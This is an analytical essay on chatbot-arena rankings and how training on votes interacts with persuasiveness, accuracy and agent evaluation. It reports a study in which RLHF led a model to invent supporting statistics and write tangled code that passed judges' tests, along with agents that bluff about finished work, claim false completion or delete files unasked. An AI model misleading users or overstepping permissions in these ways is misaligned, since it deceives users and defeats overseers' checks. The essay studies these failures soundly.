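Before training, the chatbot scored 1,178. Five of the nine reward models raised its score, and the other four left it about the same or slightly lower, so training on a reward model's preferences doesn't guarantee more votes. The largest gain was 38 points, which cut the chatbot's gap with the unmodified Llama 3.1 70B, a model with almost nine times as many parameters, from 50 points to 12. The votes don't show whether the training also narrowed the gap in capability.

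The reward model that was best at recognising right answers also produced the most popular chatbot. The two columns in the table correlate at about 0.6, based on rounded figures, but with only nine reward models the true correlation could be anywhere from about zero to 0.9. InternLM2 is a clear exception, because its larger version recognised right answers slightly more often than the smaller one but produced a chatbot that scored 31 points lower.

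Frick and colleagues found that how often a reward model agreed with arena voters about individual battles predicted its chatbot's popularity better than measures of correctness did. The best measures of agreement reached a correlation of 0.77 or slightly more. Frick and colleagues explain the difference by noting that correctness and human preference "do not necessarily align". That is reasonable, but with nine cases, a difference between 0.6 and 0.77 could easily be chance. When they repeated the analysis with style-controlled scores, agreement with voters predicted popularity slightly less well, while the measures of correctness predicted it as well as before. We would expect this if reward models partly learn voters' taste in style.

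They also tested a crude baseline that favours the longer answer. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, but this baseline picked the right answer only 46% of the time on average, and 31% of the time in programming. So when one chatbot answers the same checkable question several times, its longer answers are no more likely to be right than its shorter ones. A reward model that has learned from voters to favour length would push a chatbot towards longer answers to such questions without making it more accurate.

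Frick and colleagues also found that a reward model's performance in its worst subjects predicted the outcome better than its average performance did. They suggest that a chatbot in training can exploit any area where its reward model performs poorly.

### Can training on votes teach a model to mislead?

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) makes the strongest claim about training on votes. It argues that standard RLHF can unintentionally make a model better at convincing people it is right without making it right more often.

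Their main task used questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens. Each question had one right answer and one tempting wrong one. A version of Llama 2 7B chose an answer and argued for it. The researchers then trained it further, using a reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes. In a second version of the experiment, they used a reward model trained on people's judgements of arguments about such questions. In a third, they used programming problems and gave rewards for passing the two easiest tests of each program, because they had seen that people check programs with a few simple tests.

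The researchers hired 35 people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, to judge the answers to 250 questions. The judges saw the passage, the two options and the model's argument, and had three minutes to decide which option was right. They earned twice as much for a correct decision. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each and could run their own tests. None of the judges knew whether an answer came from the model before or after the extra training.

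| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Judges' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval, the share of answers that judges accepted as right, rose in all three cases, while the share that were right barely changed. The false positive rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so its arguments are compared on the same questions. After the model was trained on arena votes, judges accepted 70% of these wrong answers, and their decisions overall were hardly better than chance.

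After the training on arena votes, 76% of the judges made more mistakes, so a few gullible judges can't explain the result. The judges hadn't stopped trying either, since they used the full three minutes both before and after the training. Most people would need around a quarter of an hour to read 5,000 tokens, so judges had to rely heavily on the argument, much as arena voters do when they ask about something they don't know.

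Before training, the model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, and judges noticed. Kim and colleagues' participants also used such contradictions to catch wrong answers. After training, the model's arguments were consistent, and it made up evidence that sounded more relevant. In one case, it invented statistics about the economic benefits of free access to research, and the judge cited them as a reason for agreeing. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that was hard to read but passed the judges' own tests.

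### What the critics found

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) set out to build on this work and found problems in its code, which they report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* During training, the program cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens, about a tenth of its length. GPT-4o, which they used to check the shortened passages, judged that 86 to 89% no longer contained enough information to answer the questions. The reward model received none of the passage, only the question, the two options and the model's argument.

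The model therefore usually couldn't work out the right answer, and the reward model couldn't have recognised a right answer, so training could reward only convincing arguments. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, the model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. Wen and colleagues had not mentioned the cuts or the missing passage in their report.

The critics then corrected the experiment that used arena votes. They gave both models the full passage, which meant switching to Llama 3.1 8B because Llama 2 can't process texts that long. They also had the model reason before it answered, and instructed the reward model to check quotations and evidence. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had fallen from about 52% to about 50%.

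To find out which change mattered, the critics restored the cuts to the passage and kept the other changes. Accuracy then stayed close to guessing, so access to the passage explains most of the improvement. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, which means the decline in the original experiment also depended on the older model or its instructions. The critics lacked the computing time to find out which.

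They did not repair the other two experiments. In the programming task, the program had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited answers to 384 tokens, which could have encouraged dense, unreadable code. Still, they would be surprised if this explained most of the effect there.

Wen and colleagues replied, in a section of the same critique, that the flawed reward models were part of the design. They wanted to imitate human judges who can't check a long text in the time they have, as in Khan and colleagues' debates, where the judges hadn't read the story. They still call the result unintended because they never told the model to deceive anyone or rewarded it for doing so. They added that widely used training software commonly cuts long texts, even if the largest AI companies can afford to avoid it.

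The comparison with the debates is weak. Khan and colleagues' judges could see which quotations were genuine, and in the debates they also heard an opponent, but the reward model had neither aid. The shortened passages are even harder to defend as a simulation of human limits, because they restricted the information available to the model as well as what its judge could check. A developer who wanted correct answers would try to avoid both problems.

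The original study therefore doesn't show that ordinary training on arena votes leaves accuracy unchanged. In the only repaired experiment, the model's accuracy rose by 23 points with a reward model trained on the same kind of votes. Any biases in those votes did not stop the model from becoming more accurate when it had the information it needed.

But the critics found no fault in the measurements on people. Human judges who had the passage in front of them accepted far more of the model's wrong answers after its training. So a reward model trained on arena votes can teach a chatbot to argue more convincingly for wrong answers, at least when neither model can identify the right answer. Chatbots do get such questions, for example about obscure facts that they never learned and that the user can't easily check. The experiment doesn't show how common these questions are in arenas, or how often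 today's models make up an answer instead of saying that they don't have one.

Chandna and colleagues did not rerun the human study, so nobody knows how convincing the repaired model's remaining mistakes are. Suppose the share of wrong answers that judges accept had risen as much as in the original study, from 46.7% to 70.2%. Before training, 51% of the answers were wrong, so judges would have accepted wrong answers in 24% of all cases. After training, 28% were wrong, so they would have done so in 20% of cases. People would be misled slightly less often overall, but a given mistake would be much harder to catch. Both the improvement in accuracy and the more convincing mistakes would raise the model's score in an arena.

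## Which changes to arenas make votes more informative?

Arenas can make votes harder to win without better answers, though they can't stop developers from training models to win votes. Style control does this by adjusting how scores are calculated after people have voted. An arena can also change which prompts count, who votes and how carefully voters judge, or add evidence that doesn't come from votes.

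### Harder prompts

If two models answer a prompt well, voters have little to compare except presentation. Arena therefore ranks models separately on harder prompts. Its Hard category covers about a third of all prompts, according to Arena. Arena Expert, launched in November 2025, covers only 5.5% of prompts, which the site selects for their specificity and the depth of reasoning they require.

The choice of prompts can change scores a lot. Arena's *Studying the Frontier* compared the general and expert scores of 139 models in December 2025, with style control applied. Claude Opus 4.5 trailed Grok 4.1 by 5 points on general prompts (1,460 to 1,465) but led it by 105 on expert prompts (1,545 to 1,440). Voters would therefore choose Opus over Grok about 49% of the time on general prompts and 65% of the time on expert prompts.

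Models that reason before answering typically scored 15 points higher on expert prompts than on general ones, while other models typically scored 9 points lower. Versions of GPT-4o scored 29 to 39 points lower. Their manner may have won them votes on easy prompts, but they were also older models, which we would expect to struggle with hard prompts.

Differences in capability can also have little effect on a general ranking because hard prompts are rare. On difficult prompts in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown* (2025), Claude models with extended thinking beat the same models without it. Their advantage made little difference to the overall ranking because most prompts needed no more than a high-school or undergraduate education.

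The wider gaps between models on expert prompts may come from differences in subject, such as more programming, rather than from more accurate voting. Arena also selects these prompts by their content, and someone can write a detailed question without being able to spot a subtle error in the answer. Comparing the expert ranking with tests that have checkable results would show whether it reflects capability more closely.

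Expert rankings also rest on fewer votes. If 5.5% of a model's votes come from expert prompts, its margin of error in the expert ranking is about 4.3 times as wide, so a margin of 5 points becomes 21. That is narrow enough to separate Opus 4.5 from Grok 4.1, but not two models a few points apart.

Prompt-to-Leaderboard, a method that Chatbot Arena's researchers published in 2025, divides prompts more finely. They trained a language model on past votes to predict every chatbot's Bradley–Terry score for each individual prompt. In the earlier example, a model wins 64% of battles over programming questions and 40% of all others. Ideally, the method would put that model 100 points ahead for a request to fix code and 70 points behind for a request to write a poem.

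Arena's router, Max, similarly uses more than five million votes to send each prompt to the model predicted to do best (Arena, 2026). But predictions learned from votes also repeat voters' mistakes. If voters rarely notice invented legal cases, models that invent them won't rank lower in the predictions for legal questions.

### Different voters and different tastes

Scale AI changed who votes by admitting only verified users and allowing each person one account, which makes it harder to vote repeatedly under different names. About 89% of its users have a college degree, and their median age is 31. Users who have taken part in fewer than 20 battles account for 95% of all battles, so a few enthusiasts don't dominate the ranking.

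Educated voters still respond to presentation, since Scale AI's users favoured long and heavily formatted answers. But they may be better at noticing errors, as people with master's degrees were in Wu and Aji's experiment. Scale AI's votes record only preferences, so they can't show whether its users notice more errors.

If arena operators know who the voters are, they can also rank models separately for each group, but small groups give imprecise scores. People aged 55 or over make up 7.4% of Scale AI's users. If they cast the same share of votes, the margin of error on the score of the top model, GPT-5 Chat, would grow from about 8 points in the overall ranking to about 30 in theirs. GPT-5 Chat led the second model by only 19 points overall.

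Scale AI also promises not to give outsiders the votes behind its ranking, or similar data less than 60 days old. This makes it harder for developers to train on the latest votes, but doesn't stop them from learning voters' tastes, which probably change little in two months.

Even a perfectly representative group of voters may disagree about what makes an answer good. Suppose 60% of voters like short answers and choose model A over the wordier B 70% of the time, while the other 40% choose B 70% of the time. A then wins 54% of battles and leads by 28 rating points. But it leads by 147 points among people who like short answers and trails by 147 among the rest. If the share who like short answers falls to 45%, A trails overall by 14 points, even though no voter's preferences have changed. An average ranking estimates which model would win a vote among the site's users, and that model may be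 a poor choice for many of them.

*Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) compared individual users' rankings of models with the overall ranking, using Chatbot Arena votes from 2023. It calculated a separate ranking for each of the 115 users, out of 13,383, who had voted in at least 25 battles. The average correlation between these personal rankings and the overall ranking was 0.43 with Elo ratings and 0.04, or practically no relation, with the Bradley–Terry model. The paper concludes that the overall ranking is a poor guide to most people's preferences.

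Most users cast too few votes to support that conclusion. The 115 users wrote an average of 59 different prompts each, and with 20 models, each model appeared in only about six of a typical user's battles. By the square-root rule, a personal score based on six battles has a margin of error of about 280 points. If everyone had identical tastes and the models' true scores had a standard deviation of 100 points (an invented figure), chance errors would still lower the average correlation to about 0.6. The observed correlation of 0.43 could still partly reflect real differences in taste, but much less than it appears to.

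The figure of 0.04 is even less reliable. Gârbacea and colleagues think the Bradley–Terry model is more sensitive to individual preferences, but both figures come from the same votes. A more likely explanation is that many models won or lost all of their few battles with a given user. The Bradley–Terry model then has no finite best score for them, and their order depends on how the software handles such cases. Elo avoids this problem because each battle changes a rating by only a limited amount.

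A better test would split each person's votes in half and check whether one half predicts the other better than the overall ranking does. In *Social Arena*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) made a similar check for kinds of situation instead of people. They had 15 models play characters in social scenes, then compared rankings from random halves of the votes. Within a situation such as friendship, family or romance, the rankings from the two halves agreed well, but the rankings for different situations did not. Which model people prefer therefore depends on the situation, and not only on chance.

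### More careful judging

Judges in Social Arena also have to do much more than voters in an ordinary arena. Wang and colleagues recruited and trained annotators, and at least three judged each pair of answers. The annotators had to explain their choices in writing and assess nine aspects separately, including the character's behaviour and its grasp of other people's emotions and beliefs. The majority decided each battle, and the researchers discarded cases where all three disagreed.

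These judgements were fairly consistent. On a sample of 152 battles with four possible verdicts (either answer, both good or both poor), a single annotator agreed with a panel of three experts 84% of the time. Four language models agreed with the panel only 43 to 45% of the time. In Search Arena, voters and experts agreed 68% of the time with just two options.

Training can make annotators more consistent without making them more accurate. It teaches them to apply the same standard, whether or not it is a good one, and a social scene has no correct answer to check their judgments against. Requiring written explanations may also make people less impressed by length. Bharadwaj and colleagues' judges, who also had to justify their choices in writing, rejected padded answers two-thirds of the time. To test whether the writing caused this, researchers could have people judge the same pairs with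 and without it.

Careful judging is expensive. Social Arena cost $132,400 for 5,702 scenarios, or about $23 each. At that price, the nine million votes in Arena's text ranking would cost over $200 million. With 50 to 80 battles for each pair of models, the margins of error on Social Arena's scores should be roughly 20 to 26 points, too wide to separate closely matched models. An arena could instead have careful judges review a sample of its ordinary battles to measure how often its voters are wrong.

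Another approach is to let voters try the answers. In Arena's web development battles, voters compare the websites that the models built, including faulty ones, according to Epoch AI's *Text Arena (Coding)*. *Computer Agent Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar platform for AI agents that operate a computer. Two agents work on cloud-hosted computers, and the platform collects people's preferences as structured feedback.

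Trying a program makes it easier for voters to notice a button that does nothing, but not insecure password storage. Similarly, sources help only voters who read them. In Search Arena, irrelevant citations won almost as many votes as supporting ones.

Arena has also tested AI agents that try out applications and judge them. In November 2026, Arena reported that training a model only on these agents' judgements had raised the model's score by 50 points, which would mean winning 57% of battles against the earlier version. This suggests that training models to build working software can also win votes, although the agents may have been influenced by the applications' appearance too.

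### Checking facts separately

Since July 2026, Arena has offered an alternative version of its text and search rankings that combines votes with factual accuracy. Arena says its software randomly samples battles, splits the answers into claims and keeps those that a web search could confirm or refute. AI search agents then estimate the probability that each claim is true, and Arena adjusts these estimates using a set of claims whose accuracy it already knows.

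The answer with the higher average probability wins the factual comparison, and a larger difference counts as a clearer win. An answer without checkable claims ties with one whose claims are mostly true and beats one whose claims are mostly false. Arena then fits a single set of Bradley–Terry scores to the votes and the factual comparisons, giving the comparisons a weight of 25% by default.

For two models, this works roughly like a weighted average of win rates. Suppose voters choose A over B 55% of the time, but A wins only 40% of the factual comparisons. A's combined win rate is 0.75 × 55% + 0.25 × 40%, or about 51%, and its lead falls from 35 rating points to 9. A would lose the lead only if its factual win rate fell below 35%.

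Arena checked more than 1.3 million claims from about 130,000 text battles and rated 87% of them as true. Answers averaged five checkable claims. If errors were independent, about half of answers with five claims would contain at least one error. Errors probably cluster in certain answers, so the real share should be lower, but false claims are still common.

Across models, factual accuracy had only a weak positive correlation with popularity. OpenAI's newest models tended to be more accurate and Anthropic's more popular. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's Ernie 5.1 dropped sharply when accuracy was given more weight. These results come from the company that publishes the ordinary text ranking, and they are strong evidence that the ranking is a poor guide to factual accuracy.

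Voters may reasonably value detail, and a model that gives more of it has more chances to make errors, so the result doesn't show that voters like false claims. The correlation would also be weak if most of the models were about equally accurate.

The factual score also has weaknesses. It counts every claim equally, so a wrong birthday lowers it as much as a wrong dose of medicine. A developer could raise a model's average by padding its answers with obvious truths. The search agents may make the same factual errors as the models they check. Users have to switch the factual ranking on, so a developer can still top the default ranking on votes alone.

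### Measuring what agents do

Arena also ranks models as agents, which carry out long tasks such as building a website or analysing files. In Agent Mode, a user works with a single unnamed model instead of comparing two. The site picks the model at random for each session, so on average every model gets similar users and tasks. A model's score on each measure is the average outcome of its sessions minus the average across all models, with recent sessions counting more (Arena, 2026).

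The overall ranking averages four measures with equal weight. The table uses the definitions that Arena (2026) published in November and the revisions to steerability and bash reliability that Arena announced in the autumn. Bash is a language for typing commands to a computer.

| Measure | What improves the score | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Task completion | The user's last click on a task is approval | User's clicks |
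| Praise and complaint | The user praises the work more than they complain about it | User's messages |
| Steerability | The user rarely has to correct the model, and accepts its fixes | User's messages |
| Bash reliability | Few commands fail because of the model's own mistakes | A language model's reading of the session |

Three of the four measures depend on whether the user is satisfied, so persuasiveness can still help. An agent that falsely claims to have tested a program may get both a click of approval and a thank-you. Arena found that agents sometimes present incomplete work as finished, which it calls "bluffing". The fourth measure, bash reliability, doesn't depend on what the user believes, but a model can run every command without a mistake and still build the wrong thing.

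Random assignment makes the comparison fairer than letting users choose models, but it can't correct for missing feedback. The task completion score counts only tasks that users explicitly approve or reject, so if frustrated users leave without doing either, a model's score may be too high. Arena may also switch models during a session when a response is likely to fail, which makes it harder to attribute the outcome to one model.

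The measures can produce different winners. Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) for 22 November used more than a million sessions with 69 models. Claude Fable 5.2 led the overall ranking by 107 points, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 led it by 8 points on task completion, so Fable's overall lead must come from the other measures. Fable 5.2 ranked eighth on the text ranking that month.

In October 2026, Arena added an Alignment Index, which tracks three kinds of failure:

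- **Unauthorised action:** the agent does something beyond what the user asked for or permitted, such as deleting files.
- **False attribution:** the agent attributes something to the user that the evidence contradicts.
- **Deceptive completion:** the agent claims to have finished a task when it hasn't.

The first edition compared 27 models over 90,000 sessions. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 were among the highest scoring, and newer generations generally did better than older ones. Deceptive completion is particularly relevant to persuasiveness because it is an agent's version of a convincing wrong answer. The index can penalise a false claim that the user believed, whereas a vote or click of approval would reward it. But Arena publishes the index separately, so these failures don't directly lower a model's place in the main agent ranking.

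Reviewing 90,000 sessions at five minutes each would take people 7,500 hours, so language models presumably do most of the judging. Language models can also be biased: Arena found in September 2026 that, as judges, they prefer their own answers 70% more often than people do. They may be fairer when looking for specific failures than when choosing between answers, as they did in that study. Arena could check this by having people review a random sample of sessions and by using judges from several companies.

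### When the ranked companies pay

Some of the developers that Arena ranks also pay it for evaluations, and Constantin reported that Arena's revenue more than tripled between December 2025 and June 2026. A company in this position could be tempted to favour its customers. It could do so without altering votes, because it decides which models to show more often, which measures to include and which ranking visitors see first.

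In its April 2026 rules, Arena responds that outsiders can check its work because it publishes its ranking code and methods, keeps a public log of changes and releases a share of its data. Under the same rules, Arena can't stop testing a public model once it has begun, and it will publish the score. A developer therefore can't suppress a bad result for a model it has already released, but it can still withdraw an unreleased model.

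These safeguards would make it risky to tamper with the calculation, but they are less useful against bias in the choice of what to measure. The released votes are only a fraction of the total, and readers can't tell from the code whether Arena chose a measure for good reasons.

The September 2026 change to the steerability measure shows how much discretion Arena has. Models used to get credit for fixing mistakes after a correction, but not for avoiding them. Arena argued that this left out an advantage of the newest leading models, which need fewer corrections. The change makes sense, since a model shouldn't score higher by making more mistakes. But Arena justified it partly by pointing to the models that would benefit, and some of those models' developers may be Arena's customers.

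None of this is evidence that Arena has favoured a paying developer. Arena also has a strong commercial reason not to, because its evaluations would lose much of their value if people stopped trusting its rankings. Some of its findings are unwelcome to large developers, as the factual ranking was to Meta.

Arena also funds outside research on evaluation, but researchers who depend on its money aren't fully independent. A stronger safeguard would be for Arena to publish which developers pay it and how much, and to announce changes to its method before calculating how they affect the rankings. Outsiders could then test whether the changes help paying developers more than others.
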